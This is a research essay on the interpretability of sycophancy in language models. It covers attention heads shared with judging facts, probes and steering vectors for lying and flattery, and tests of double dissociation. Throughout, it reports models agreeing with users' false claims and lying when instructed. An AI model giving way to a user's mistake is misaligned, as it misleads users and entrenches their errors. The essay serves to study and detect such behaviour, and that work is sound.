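Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a model that agrees with a user's false claim internally registers the error or treats the claim no differently from a true one. He examined twelve open models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

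In Pandey's sycophancy task, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In a second task, which uses different questions, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. Half of the proposed answers and statements are false. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", but he defines "lying" as a signal inside the model that separates false statements from true ones, not as an intention to deceive. The model tells no lies in this task, so "judging facts" is a clearer name.

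He then ranked each model's attention heads separately for each task:

1. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies.
2. Average this over the prompts with a false claim, and separately over the prompts with a true one.
3. Subtract one average from the other, and take the length of the result as the head's score.
4. Keep the K heads with the highest scores, where K is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up.

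For example, a head that adds (2, 1) on average after a false claim and (0, 1) after a true one scores 2. A head that adds (5, 5) in both cases scores 0, even if it contributes a lot to the reply.

With this choice of K, two random lists would share about one head on average. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K is 15 and the expected overlap is 15 × 15 / 208, or 1.08 heads. Its lists for sycophancy and judging facts shared 13 heads, or 87%. Across the twelve models, the median share was 67% and the lowest was 40%, in Microsoft's Phi-4. In eight models, Pandey also shuffled the heads within each layer to test whether the lists overlapped only because important heads cluster in certain layers. The real overlap was still far larger than shuffling produced.

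Some of the overlap has nothing to do with truth, because certain heads are active in almost any task. When Pandey replaced judging facts with a question-answering task that needed no judgement of correctness, 5 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B still matched those for sycophancy. The 87% overlap should therefore be compared with a baseline nearer 33% than the 7% expected by chance. A finer analysis, which broke Llama-3.1-8B's activations into thousands of learned features, gave a similar result. Sycophancy shared 41 of its top 100 features with judging facts, but also 24 with sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

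### Whether the shared heads do the same work

A head could rank high on both lists and still do a different job in each task. To test for this, Pandey traced the connections between heads with path patching. He ran the model on a prompt with a false claim and on a matching prompt with a true one, copied the signal along a single connection from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections.

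He also added a task in which the prompt tells the model to lie. The correlations among the three tasks were still above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.988 in Phi-4. A few very strong connections can produce a correlation this high, so repeating the calculation with an unrelated task would help show how much of the correlation concerns truth.

In some models the match was much weaker. Pandey also ranked heads by how much the answer changed when he copied a single head's output from one run into the other. By this ranking, sycophancy and judging facts shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B had an overlap of 21 out of 32 under the earlier ranking. Three out of 15 is more than expected by chance, but it is weak evidence for a single circuit.

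Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore seem to reduce sycophancy by adding a signal that the user is wrong. Pandey concludes that a sycophantic model usually represents the error internally, but later processing overrides the signal.

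His account extends *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes sycophancy as an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers. Wang, Li and colleagues found that claims beginning "I believe" produced more sycophancy than claims beginning "They believe", and that the first-person wording disturbed the deeper layers more.

Silencing the 13 heads changed how the model responded to users but not how accurately it judged facts. This is hard to reconcile with a shared mechanism, because Pandey's ranking placed these heads among the most important for judging facts. The model may have other ways of judging an isolated statement but not of resisting a user. Or the heads may pass on a judgement the model has already made elsewhere, and only its reply to the user depends on them doing so.

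### Different effects in different models

Silencing its shared heads had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, lowering its rate of agreement with the user by 61 percentage points from 100%. A rate of 100% can only fall, but Pandey also measured how strongly each model preferred agreeing to disagreeing, which can rise or fall. The intervention weakened this preference in Qwen3-8B and strengthened it in the five other models he tested this way. He suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model's starting balance between agreeing and disagreeing.

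Model size also matters. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 points, which he could not distinguish from the effect of doing the same to random heads. The 57 heads are about 1% of the model's 5,120, and Pandey thinks other parts of a large model can perform the same function. At this scale, he claims that the heads are sufficient but not uniquely necessary.

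The shared heads are "sufficient" only in a modest sense. Copying their activations from a run with a true claim into a run with a false one restored about 13% of the difference between the two runs, compared with less than 1% for random heads. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream had a larger effect, raising sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, a later version with updated training.

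The override was also harder to find in the large model. Researchers can convert the residual stream at any layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Pandey used this method to compare cases in which the model ended up disagreeing with a wrong user with cases in which it gave way. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between them was largest at layer 19 of 26 and shrank by more than half by the end, as if later layers had overridden an earlier answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the end. At least by this method, the description of sycophancy as "registering an error and then overriding it" fits the small models better than the large one.

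### What sycophancy shares with lying

Sycophancy and judging facts seem to share a way of recognizing that a claim is false. This recognition is one part of lying, as is knowing the answer, but politely correcting a user also requires it. It therefore cannot by itself show that sycophancy and lying are the same kind of behavior, or distinguish either from honesty.

Pandey's method makes this result more likely. His sycophancy direction contrasts prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, regardless of how the model replies, so it tracks whether the user is wrong rather than whether the model gives in. Recognizing a false answer that a user has proposed and recognizing a false statement on its own are nearly the same task in two formats, so we expect them to use many of the same heads.

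The overlap with lying in the ordinary sense is smaller. Across seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads when a prompt ordered the model to assert something false. In Gemma-2-2B the two lists shared 6 of 15 heads, only one more than sycophancy shared with a task that did not involve correctness. Pandey used only one form of instruction. He attributes the lowest figures to where the lists are cut off, because the rankings of all the heads still agreed fairly well.

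The shared signal is useful for detecting false statements in some models. Pandey trained probes to recognize that a user was wrong, then used them to pick out false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These results look better than those of Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Pandey suggests that Ying and colleagues' probes had learned details specific to each task along with the shared signal. Ying and colleagues also examined replies the model had written, while Pandey examined the end of the prompt, where the model only has to register whether the claim is false.

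### Opinions, and a grouping that cuts across the words

Pandey also studied agreement on matters without a right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked near the top again. In Llama-3.3-70B, 29 heads were on all three top lists, for sycophancy, judging facts and agreeing on opinions. But the heads wrote in a different direction for opinions. The cosine between the opinion direction and the direction for factual correctness was below 0.14 in absolute value in every model he tested. By comparison, the top heads' outputs for sycophancy and for judging facts had an average cosine between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model.

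Earlier researchers had found little overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth, and had inferred that the two had separate mechanisms. Pandey replies that sharing heads and sharing directions are logically independent. Gemma-3-27B, which he left out of the detailed analysis, is an extreme example. Its top 15 heads for sycophancy and its top 15 for judging facts had 8 in common, but the average cosine between the outputs of its top heads was only 0.06. He attributes this to the first layer, where heads' outputs are about 100 times larger than elsewhere and so dominate any ranking by size.

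If we group behaviours by these components, agreeing with a user's false claim about Australia's capital may have more in common with lying about the capital than with agreeing with the user's opinion of pizza. The evidence would then split "sycophancy" and group part of it with part of "lying". A developer looking for errors that a model had detected but not disclosed could use one detector for both, but would need another method for agreement on opinions.

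But this regrouping depends on treating "lying" as judging facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, factual sycophancy shares 26 of its top 72 heads with lying on instruction and at least 29 with opinion agreement, so head counts alone don't place it closer to lying. The directions support the regrouping better, but Pandey's opinion direction contrasts agreeing with disagreeing, while his sycophancy direction contrasts a wrong user with a right one. Directions for such different contrasts could be at right angles even if the model used the same process to defer to users on facts and opinions.

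When Pandey switched off the heads common to all three lists and asked the models for opinions, Gemma-2-2B leaned slightly more towards agreement, but Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 percentage points less often. Pandey therefore does not claim that these heads have a consistent role in agreement about opinions.

### Layers, regions and degrees

The number of kinds can also change from one layer to the next. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the three sycophantic personas were furthest apart at layer 18 of Gemma-2. Removing their directions had little effect at any layer, but the effect was largest at layer 22 for the harmony-seeking persona and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding one. The model's next-word predictions were nearly the same for all three personas until about layer 23, so someone who looked at layer 20 would find three forms of sycophancy in the activations but only one in the predictions.

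In Buchan's experiment, the activations suggested two kinds of agreement and the steering direction only one, while the behaviour varied by degree. For each topic, he measured how often the model agreed with the side it accepted less often, so a model that agreed with both sides scored high. This rate predicted how much steering would lower agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 over the original 25 topics and 0.84 over 12 new ones. On this scale, any line between "sycophantic" and "sincere" agreement is drawn for convenience.

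Buchan takes the mismatch between the activations and the steering direction as a sign that researchers can sometimes read a distinction from a model's activations without being able to use it to steer the model. He tried only the simplest method of making a direction, and he says a more sophisticated method might work.

### Facts and opinions in two models

Whether factual and opinion sycophancy belong together may also depend on the model. The paper mentioned earlier that compares agreement about facts with agreement about opinions reports experiments on Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each conversation began with a user's false claim or strong opinion, followed by a prepared reply that corrected or questioned it. The user then objected with a phrase such as "No, that's false", and the model wrote the next reply. Another language model judged whether this reply gave in to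 the user. The researchers trained probes and made steering vectors for each subtype, then tested them on the other subtype.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies that gave way on facts** | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| **Replies that gave way on opinions** | 25.9% | 44.0% |
| **AUROC of each probe on the other subtype** | 0.87 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.61 |
| **Cosine between the two steering vectors** | 0.84 | −0.11 |
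| **Largest change from steering, vector matched to subtype** | 68 points (facts), 80 points (opinions) | 22 points (facts), 59 points (opinions) |
| **Largest change from steering, vector not matched** | 64 and 82 points | 11 and 19 points |

In Gemma, the two subtypes look like one thing in every transfer test. They look largely separate in Llama, although the unmatched vectors still had some effect. One steering vector is therefore enough for Gemma, while Llama needs two. In Llama, the matching vector changed agreement about opinions by 59 points, at least three times as much as any unmatched vector did, and the gain for facts was smaller. The researchers used this difference to improve their interventions.

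Gemma had a shared direction for sycophancy about facts and opinions, but the model gave in on three-quarters of the facts and one-quarter of the opinions. A common mechanism could still produce this difference if, for example, the model needed a stronger push to abandon an opinion than a factual claim.

Another probe could tell the two subtypes apart almost perfectly in both models. If that had been the only test, the researchers would have found a split in Gemma, where steering and transfer show none. The probe may have detected that one conversation was about the Nile and the other about museums.

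### How much of the difference is wording

The researchers also trained a classifier on the words of the replies, without the models' activations. Its AUROC on Gemma's replies was 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama's, it was 0.88 and 0.84, which is 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly rely on surface features, especially in Gemma.

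This could explain some of the difference between the models. Gemma tends to give way with explicit phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" If it uses the same phrases for facts and opinions, a probe that has learned the phrases will transfer well, whatever happened inside Gemma before it wrote them. Llama's wording may vary more when it gives way. Training the text classifier on facts and testing it on opinions would show how much transfer comes from wording alone. The researchers did take one precaution by balancing the length of sycophantic and other replies.

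Wording explains the steering results less convincingly, since steering changed what the models wrote. But the researchers steered Gemma at layer 18 and Llama at layer 10, and the subtypes may share a direction at one layer but not at another, as sycophantic and genuine agreement do. Comparing the models at all layers, with the same conversations and scoring, would be a fairer test of whether they differ.

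Pandey's results give some independent support for treating Llama-3.1-8B as unusual. It had the smallest overlap between sycophancy and judging facts when he ranked heads by their effects, and its directions for the two tasks were only slightly more alike than they would be with shuffled data. But Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found a broad separation of agreement and praise in all five of their models, found it weakest in Llama-3.1-8B. So the number of kinds may vary with both the category and the model, and a single pair of behaviours is not enough to rank models from unified to fragmented.

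The two studies seem to conflict about Gemma, most likely because they measured different contrasts. Pandey found the opinion direction at right angles to the sycophancy direction in the models he tested, including an earlier Gemma. In the other study, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B had a cosine similarity of 0.84. Pandey's sycophancy direction separates wrong users from right ones before the model replies, while the steering vectors separate replies that gave in to the user from replies that did not. Models may well judge facts and opinions differently but give in on both in the same way.

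### One model or language models in general

People who say that sycophancy is or is not a single kind rarely specify whether they mean in one model or in all of them. The two claims need different evidence, since a claim about Gemma-3-12B needs only experiments on that model. A developer who wants to repair Gemma-3-12B doesn't need evidence about others. Kim took the same position about pain in different species.

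If the answer depends on the model, a finding may not hold for the next release. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which Pandey describes as the same base model with different later training, sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared top heads changed only from 57 to 51. He found similar stability when he trained two smaller models to correct wrong users. Their sycophancy fell by 93% and 46%, but probes for a wrong user transferred to false statements about as well as before. In contrast, Ying and colleagues found that chat training moved the directions for sycophantic lying and factual truth further apart. If some internal groupings survive a given change in training and others don't, developers have to test them again whenever they update a model.

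The ranking of models by sycophancy can also depend on the mix of conversations in a benchmark. Suppose half the conversations are factual and half are about opinions. Gemma would give way in about 50% of them and Llama in about 39%, so Llama would look less sycophantic. If three-quarters of the conversations were about opinions, the figures would be about 38% for Gemma and 41% for Llama, and the ranking would reverse. A single score could at least reflect one mechanism in Gemma, but in Llama it would average two, so it is hard to know what a sycophancy leaderboard compares.

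Block's objection to species-specific theories of pain also applies here. If sycophancy has different internal structures in Gemma and Llama, something else must make both of them sycophancy. The obvious answer is a shared pattern of causes and effects, in which a user presses a mistaken view, the model gives way, and the user leaves more confident in the mistake. This is enough for a regulator or a user, who cares mainly about the effects, but it doesn't mean that a repair for one model will help another.

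A claim about language models in general would be more useful, but it is easier to refute. Llama-3.1-8B may already be a counterexample to the claim that every model has one mechanism for sycophancy. The weaker claim that most models have one could allow exceptions, as Boyd's clusters do, but to assess it we need to know how many of the models studied are independent cases. Pandey's twelve models come from five developers. His three Gemma-2 models share training data, and he cannot rule out that some models learned from the outputs of others.

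Some findings seem to be general. In all of Pandey's models, the heads for sycophancy overlapped substantially with those for judging facts, and he found some overlap, 7 of 15 heads, in a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without chat training. Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* reports a similar result for behaviour in groups of models that pass answers to one another, where a model may abandon a correct answer because the others agree on a wrong one. Base models from four families gave way in the same pattern as their chat versions, and chat training partly reduced the problem instead of causing it. However, most of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed thought that sycophancy came mainly from chat training. If base models already show the pattern, their training text is a better place to look for a common cause, at least for this form of giving way.

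These general findings concern features that most models share, and the exceptions concern how models use them. Pandey found a signal that a claim is false in every model examined, but silencing the heads that carry it had opposite effects in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B and no clear effect in Llama-3.1-70B. A general theory might therefore cover how models represent a user's error, while each model or family of models would need a separate account of how it comes to agree with the error. The general theory would then also apply to honest corrections, and the part specific to sycophancy would differ between models or families.

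"It depends on the model" would be a more satisfying answer if we could predict which models split a category. Researchers could train several copies of a small model on the same text from different random starting points, then give some copies extra conversations in which people give way on facts and others conversations in which people give way on opinions. If copies with the same training agreed about whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction, and copies with different training disagreed, the training data would explain the number of kinds. If copies with identical training disagreed, the difference between Gemma and Llama might be due to chance, which would make it a poor basis for classifying sycophancy.

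## What separate directions and selective steering can establish

Arguments for a split, whether in one model or in all of them, usually rely on one of two inferences. Researchers find different directions for two behaviours and conclude that the behaviours do not belong to a single kind. Or they steer one behaviour without changing another and conclude that separate mechanisms produce them. We can check the inference from directions by running the usual tests on a tiny model built so that we know the right answer. The inference from steering has a long history in neuropsychology, where researchers infer the structure of the mind from the abilities that brain damage destroys and those it spares.

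### Subtypes that share a signal by construction

Imagine a model that tells several types of lie. Every lie moves the activations along a shared direction g, and each type i also moves them along a direction of its own, s_i:

d_i = a·g + b·s_i

Here d_i is the average shift from honest replies to lies of type i, a is the strength of the shared signal, and b is the strength of the specific signal. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Individual replies follow a normal distribution around their average, with a variance of 1 in every direction.

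If a is 1 and b is 3, type 1 is (1, 3, 0) and type 2 is (1, 0, 3) in amounts of g, s₁ and s₂. Their dot product is 1 and each direction has length √10, so the cosine between them is 0.1 and they are about 84° apart.

To see how well a probe transfers, we need its AUROC. After we scale the probe's direction w to length 1, the scores of honest replies have a variance of 1. The scores of lies have the same variance, but their average is higher by

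δ = (w·d) / |w|

AUROC compares a random lie with a random honest reply. The gap between their scores averages δ and has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so

AUROC = Φ(δ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A probe along the type 1 direction has δ = 10/√10 = 3.16 on type 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. On type 2 it has δ = 1/√10 = 0.32, which gives 0.59. A researcher who saw directions nearly at right angles and a probe that falls almost to chance on the other type would probably report a split, even though we built the two types to share a signal.

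In this model the cosine is a²/(a² + b²), the shared signal's fraction of the squared shift in activations. It is a poor guide to how much the rest of the model uses that signal, because later layers can amplify a small shift or be unaffected by a large one.

### A joint probe succeeds either way

Adding the two directions gives (2, 3, 3). A probe along this sum has δ = 11/√22 = 2.35 and an AUROC of 0.95 on type 1 lies, and by symmetry the same on type 2. A single direction that detects both types looks like good evidence that they belong together.

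But if we set a to 0, so that the types share nothing, the summed direction becomes (0, 3, 3), which has δ = 9/√18 = 2.12 and still scores 0.93. So a direction that detects both types does not show that they have anything in common. The same doubt applies to the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their types of truth and lying together.

Testing the probe on a type not used to build it distinguishes the two cases. The table gives the AUROC of probes made by summing the directions of one, two or twenty types.

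| Types in training | Shared signal (a = 1): a trained type | Shared signal (a = 1): a new type | No shared signal (a = 0): a trained type | No shared signal (a = 0): a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| **20** | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

With twenty types, the shared parts point the same way and add up to a length of 20. The specific parts point in different directions, so their combined length is only 3 × √20, or 13.4. Only the shared part helps on a new type, which gives δ = 20/√580 = 0.83 and an AUROC of 0.72. If the types share nothing, the probe scores 0.5 on a new type, however many types it was trained on.

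Even with unlimited training types, the score would rise only to 0.76, because a signal of strength 1 can't separate the replies any better. So 0.72 is nearly the best possible score here. It would be poor for a working lie detector, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, the score from guessing.

This test needs many subtypes, and few studies have them. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for sixteen types of deception, which would be enough to try it. Researchers should leave out whole families of similar types together. If they train on a forgery type and hold out a nearly identical counterfeiting type, success shows only that those two are alike.

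A probe's good score on a new type shows that the types share something, but the shared signal g could be an artifact of the experiment, such as the style of a program that wrote all the lies. As with the lie detectors, each type needs its own matched honest replies, and the probe should give low scores to replies that only resemble the behavior.

### Why labelled examples separate so easily

Researchers often report that a probe can tell two behaviours apart as evidence that the behaviours differ in kind. This is weak evidence, because a probe can separate almost any two sets of activations.

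A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper in any way, unless the points are in a row. In general, a flat boundary in n dimensions can divide n + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so a linear probe could perfectly separate 200 replies into "lies" and "honest replies" even if a researcher had labelled them by tossing a coin.

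Testing on new examples reveals this sort of success, because a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss scores about 0.5 on them. Such testing does not rule out a difference that is real but irrelevant. With thousands of dimensions available, two collections of text on different topics will usually differ reliably along some direction. A probe could probably separate statements about cats from statements about coffee, but that would not show that the model has two kinds of belief. A useful test would check whether two behaviours differ more than groups that nobody regards as different kinds.

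Buchan made this kind of comparison in his study of agreement with both sides of a topic. He took 149 recordings in which Llama-3-8B agreed on sycophantic topics and 54 in which it agreed with plain facts. For each group he found the ten directions along which the recordings varied most, then measured the similarity of the two sets on a scale from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (identical). The similarity was 0.153. When he pooled the recordings and divided them at random into groups of the same sizes 500 times, the average similarity was 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The sycophantic and factual groups were therefore much less alike than random groups.

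However, Buchan shuffled individual trials rather than whole topics. The 203 recordings come from only 20 prompts, so each random group probably included most of the topics, while the real groups had no topic in common. Any split by topic might have given a low similarity. The sycophantic topics were also mostly matters of taste, such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee, while the factual ones included evolution and the moon landing. The similarity of 0.153 may therefore partly reflect the difference between discussing preferences and stating facts.

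A stricter control would keep each topic whole and compare the similarities from all 1,716 ways of dividing Buchan's thirteen topics into groups of seven and six. If the division into sycophantic and factual topics gave one of the lowest similarities, the difference would be unlikely to come from topics alone. The sycophantic group would also need more false factual claims that the model accepts, to rule out the contrast between taste and fact as the explanation.

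Buchan also found that his steering direction was about equally close to both groups, which seems to conflict with the separation he measured. One group's set of directions captured 31.4% of the steering direction's squared length, and the other's 33.4%.

The tiny model makes this less surprising. A direction computed from several types at once resembles the summed direction (2a, 3, 3), which is equally close to both types whatever the value of a, so equal projections are not evidence for or against a shared signal. The parallel is not exact, because Buchan's sets describe how the recordings within a group differ from one another, whereas the directions in the tiny model describe how lies differ from honest replies.

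Small samples can also make cosines too high or too low. Suppose that activations in the tiny model vary along 100 dimensions, and that a researcher computes each direction from ten lies and ten honest replies. An average of ten replies has an error variance of 0.1 in each dimension, or 10 in total. Each direction is the difference between two such averages, so sampling error adds about 20 to its squared length, raising it from 10 to about 30.

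If the researcher uses different honest replies for each type, the errors are unrelated and the products still add up to about 1. The measured cosine is then about 1/30, or 0.03, when the true one is 0.1. If both types share the same ten honest replies, the same error enters both directions and adds about 10 to that sum, so the cosine is about 11/30, or 0.37. Even if the types had nothing in common (a = 0), it would be about 10/29, or 0.34. This could have affected the 55 harm probes of Shah and colleagues, which apparently all used the same ten ordinary prompts. Larger samples and separate comparison sets remove most of the distortion.

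### Right angles and independence

Even an accurate finding that two directions are at right angles would not show that the signals along them are independent. On a chart of people's heights against their weights, the axes are at right angles, but taller people still tend to be heavier. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that two concept directions inside a model can be at right angles while the amounts of the two concepts in the activations depend on each other.

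Intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the usual difference-in-means direction for refusal with another refusal direction at right angles to it. Removing either one changed how closely the model's activations aligned with the other. Each layer computes its output from everything in the residual stream, so a change along one direction can cause a change along another in later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if removing one leaves the model's use of the other unchanged.

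### Double dissociation

Steering seems to avoid many of these problems, because it changes what a model does instead of only describing its activations. If one vector changes flattery but not sycophantic agreement, and another does the reverse, it is natural to infer two mechanisms. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' results on agreement and praise roughly fit it.

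*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the term "double dissociation" to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955. It describes a case in which one patient performs normally on task I but badly on task II, and another patient does the reverse. One patient alone is not enough to show that the tasks rely on different mechanisms. For example, a person with an injured knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because running demands more of the same knee.

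Memory research shows what the second patient adds. After his surgery, the patient H.M. could not retain new facts but could still repeat a list of six digits. Researchers at the time could explain this easily because they thought information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. Long-term memory would then need everything short-term memory needed, plus something more, which the surgery could have destroyed.

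Then Elizabeth Warrington found a patient, K.F., who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When she told the psychologist Tim Shallice, he replied that this was "theoretically impossible". Many researchers concluded from the two patients that information can enter long-term memory without passing through short-term memory for spoken material.

Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* sets out the reasoning behind such cases and its limits. His summary of the book, *Precis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991), lists several ways the results can mislead. One task may need more of a shared resource than another, people may have differed before their injuries, and the brain may reorganize itself afterwards.

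Steering has some advantages over studying patients. A researcher can test both vectors on the same model, at any strength, and then return the model to its original state. This avoids two problems with patients, who may have differed from one another before their injuries and whose brains may have reorganized afterward.

But steering adds something to the activations, so it may produce flattery by a route that the model never uses on its own. Neuropsychologists, according to Davies, assume that brain damage only removes components. Projecting a direction out is closer to an injury, but its effects can differ greatly from those of adding the direction, as Jain and colleagues found for sycophantic personas.

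### One dial can look like two

Shallice's worry about resources shows how a single system can produce a double dissociation. Two tasks could depend on the same system, with task I surviving mild damage and then collapsing while task II declines steadily.

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient A, mild damage** | 95% | 80% |
| **Patient B, severe damage** | 5% | 20% |

Patient A may do better on task I than on task II, and patient B better on task II than on task I, even though A outperforms B on both tasks. This looks like a double dissociation, but B may simply have lost more of the same resource. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. Losing different amounts of one resource cannot explain a result in which A beats B on task I and B beats A on task II.

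The same comparison reveals the floor and ceiling problem that affected Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering of agreement. This problem can arise when a model accepts every true claim and no false ones.

| | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 0% | 100% |
| **Vector 1** | 15% | 100% |
| **Vector 2** | 0% | 90% |

Vector 1 gives the higher rate in both columns, so a single readiness to agree could explain the result, even though it is a perfect double dissociation if we compare the sizes of the changes, as most measures of selective steering do. We could rule out a single readiness to agree only if one vector produced more agreement with false claims than the other vector did, and also less agreement with true ones.

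In Buchan's results, the same vector seems to target sycophancy under one prompt and honesty under another. When he asked for the model's opinion as a friend in casual conversation, the vector cut agreement on sycophantic topics from 93% to 41% but agreement with true facts only from 100% to 97%. When he used a neutral prompt, the same vector at the same strength cut sycophantic agreement from 5% to 0% and agreement with true facts from 100% to 70%. The results differ partly because the neutral prompt left almost no sycophancy to remove. The figures are rough because each percentage for facts comes from about 30 replies.

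John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a more general check in 1988 and returned to the subject in a 2003 *Cortex* editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* Kadlec and van Rooij explain the idea in *Beyond Existence*. Suppose one process drives two tasks, and performance on each task either only improves or only worsens as that process gets stronger. Plotting performance on one task against the other then gives a single curve that always rises or always falls. Dunn and Kirsner looked for a reversed association, in which performance on the two tasks changes in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. No such curve fits this pattern, so there must be at least two processes.

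To apply this to steering, researchers would measure flattery and sycophantic agreement under many vectors and strengths, then plot one rate against the other. If all the points lie close to one rising curve, a single underlying variable is enough to explain them. This test assumes that each behaviour responds in a consistent direction, which holds only at moderate strengths. In Buchan's experiment, fewer than 68% of replies were usable at the highest strength, so points from that range could fall off the curve just because the model had stopped making sense.

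A reversed association can establish that there is more than one process, but not that each behaviour has its own. Kadlec and van Rooij show that such an association can occur when both tasks use both processes, and even when one process depends on the other.

### Shared machinery with separate ends

In the same *Cortex* discussion, *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) describes two people, one allergic to prawns but not peanuts and the other allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The same system digests both foods, and only some small chemical steps differ. But somebody who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude from these two people that the body digests prawns and peanuts in separate systems.

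In a language model, a single early signal that the user wants approval could feed both compliments and agreement in this way. Vectors that act only on the later steps would be fully selective but would not reveal the shared signal. The tiny model has a milder version of this problem. Steering along the whole type 1 direction moves a reply 10 units on a scale that measures type 1 and 1 unit on a scale that measures type 2. This passes a rule that the target type must move at least three times as much as the other type, even though the two share a signal.

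Chater also describes tasks that differ only in their back-up strategies. People normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. The two injuries produce a double dissociation, although healthy people use the same body parts for both tasks. Similarly, removing a shared direction from a model might stop sycophantic agreement but not flattery only because other attention heads can take over for flattery. Pandey suspected something like this when silencing the shared heads of a large model had little effect.

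Separate processes could also lead into a shared one. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divided the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into components. On ordinary prompts, steering with one component produced safety warnings, and steering with another made the model deflect by talking about itself. At layer 20, removing the first mainly affected responses to harmful requests, and removing the second mainly affected responses to questions about the model. According to the paper, this result fits either two separate refusal circuits or two classifiers that pass their results to shared machinery.

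Removing the components at other layers gave some evidence about whether there are two mechanisms or one. At layer 31, removing the component for harmful requests changed the model's compliance with them by 0.75, but it also changed compliance with questions about the model by 0.65. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The paper suggests that this late layer handles the wording of refusals more than the reason for them. Researchers who studied only layer 31 might therefore have reported one mechanism instead of the two indicated by layer 20.

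The best layer for detecting a signal may also be a poor place to test for shared mechanisms. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested probing and steering at all 28 layers of a Qwen model that handles text, images and sound. Probing accuracy rose steadily and peaked at layer 27. Steering worked best at layer 20 and had almost no effect in the earliest and latest layers. If researchers steer at the layer where their probe works best and see no change in the bystander, the reason may be that steering there has little effect on anything.

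Side effects of steering also do not prove that behaviours share a mechanism. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a model with only two dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles. If they are spread evenly, each pair is 120° apart and has a cosine of −0.5, so steering the model by adding one unit of any concept takes away half a unit of each of the others, even though the concepts are unrelated.

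### Networks without parts

Neuropsychologists usually assumed that a double dissociation required at least distinct parts. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged this assumption with an artificial neural network that learned to pronounce written words by way of their meaning. He wanted to reproduce a pattern seen in two patients. According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, C.A.V. read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones.

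Plaut's network had no part reserved for abstract or concrete words, but damaging it in different places could impair either type more than the other. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that both types used the same two sets of connections, in different proportions. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network could rely more on the connections among those features to fill in missing ones. Abstract words had fewer features and depended more on the connections from spelling to meaning. Damage to the connections from spelling therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the connections among features hurt concrete words more.

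Bullinaria thinks that much of the disagreement is about the word "module", because the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two types of word. He also warns that in small networks a single unit can act as a module, so random damage produces dissociations that would disappear in a larger network. In his simulations with many more units, random damage produced a dissociation in only one direction after he controlled for how often the network saw each item.

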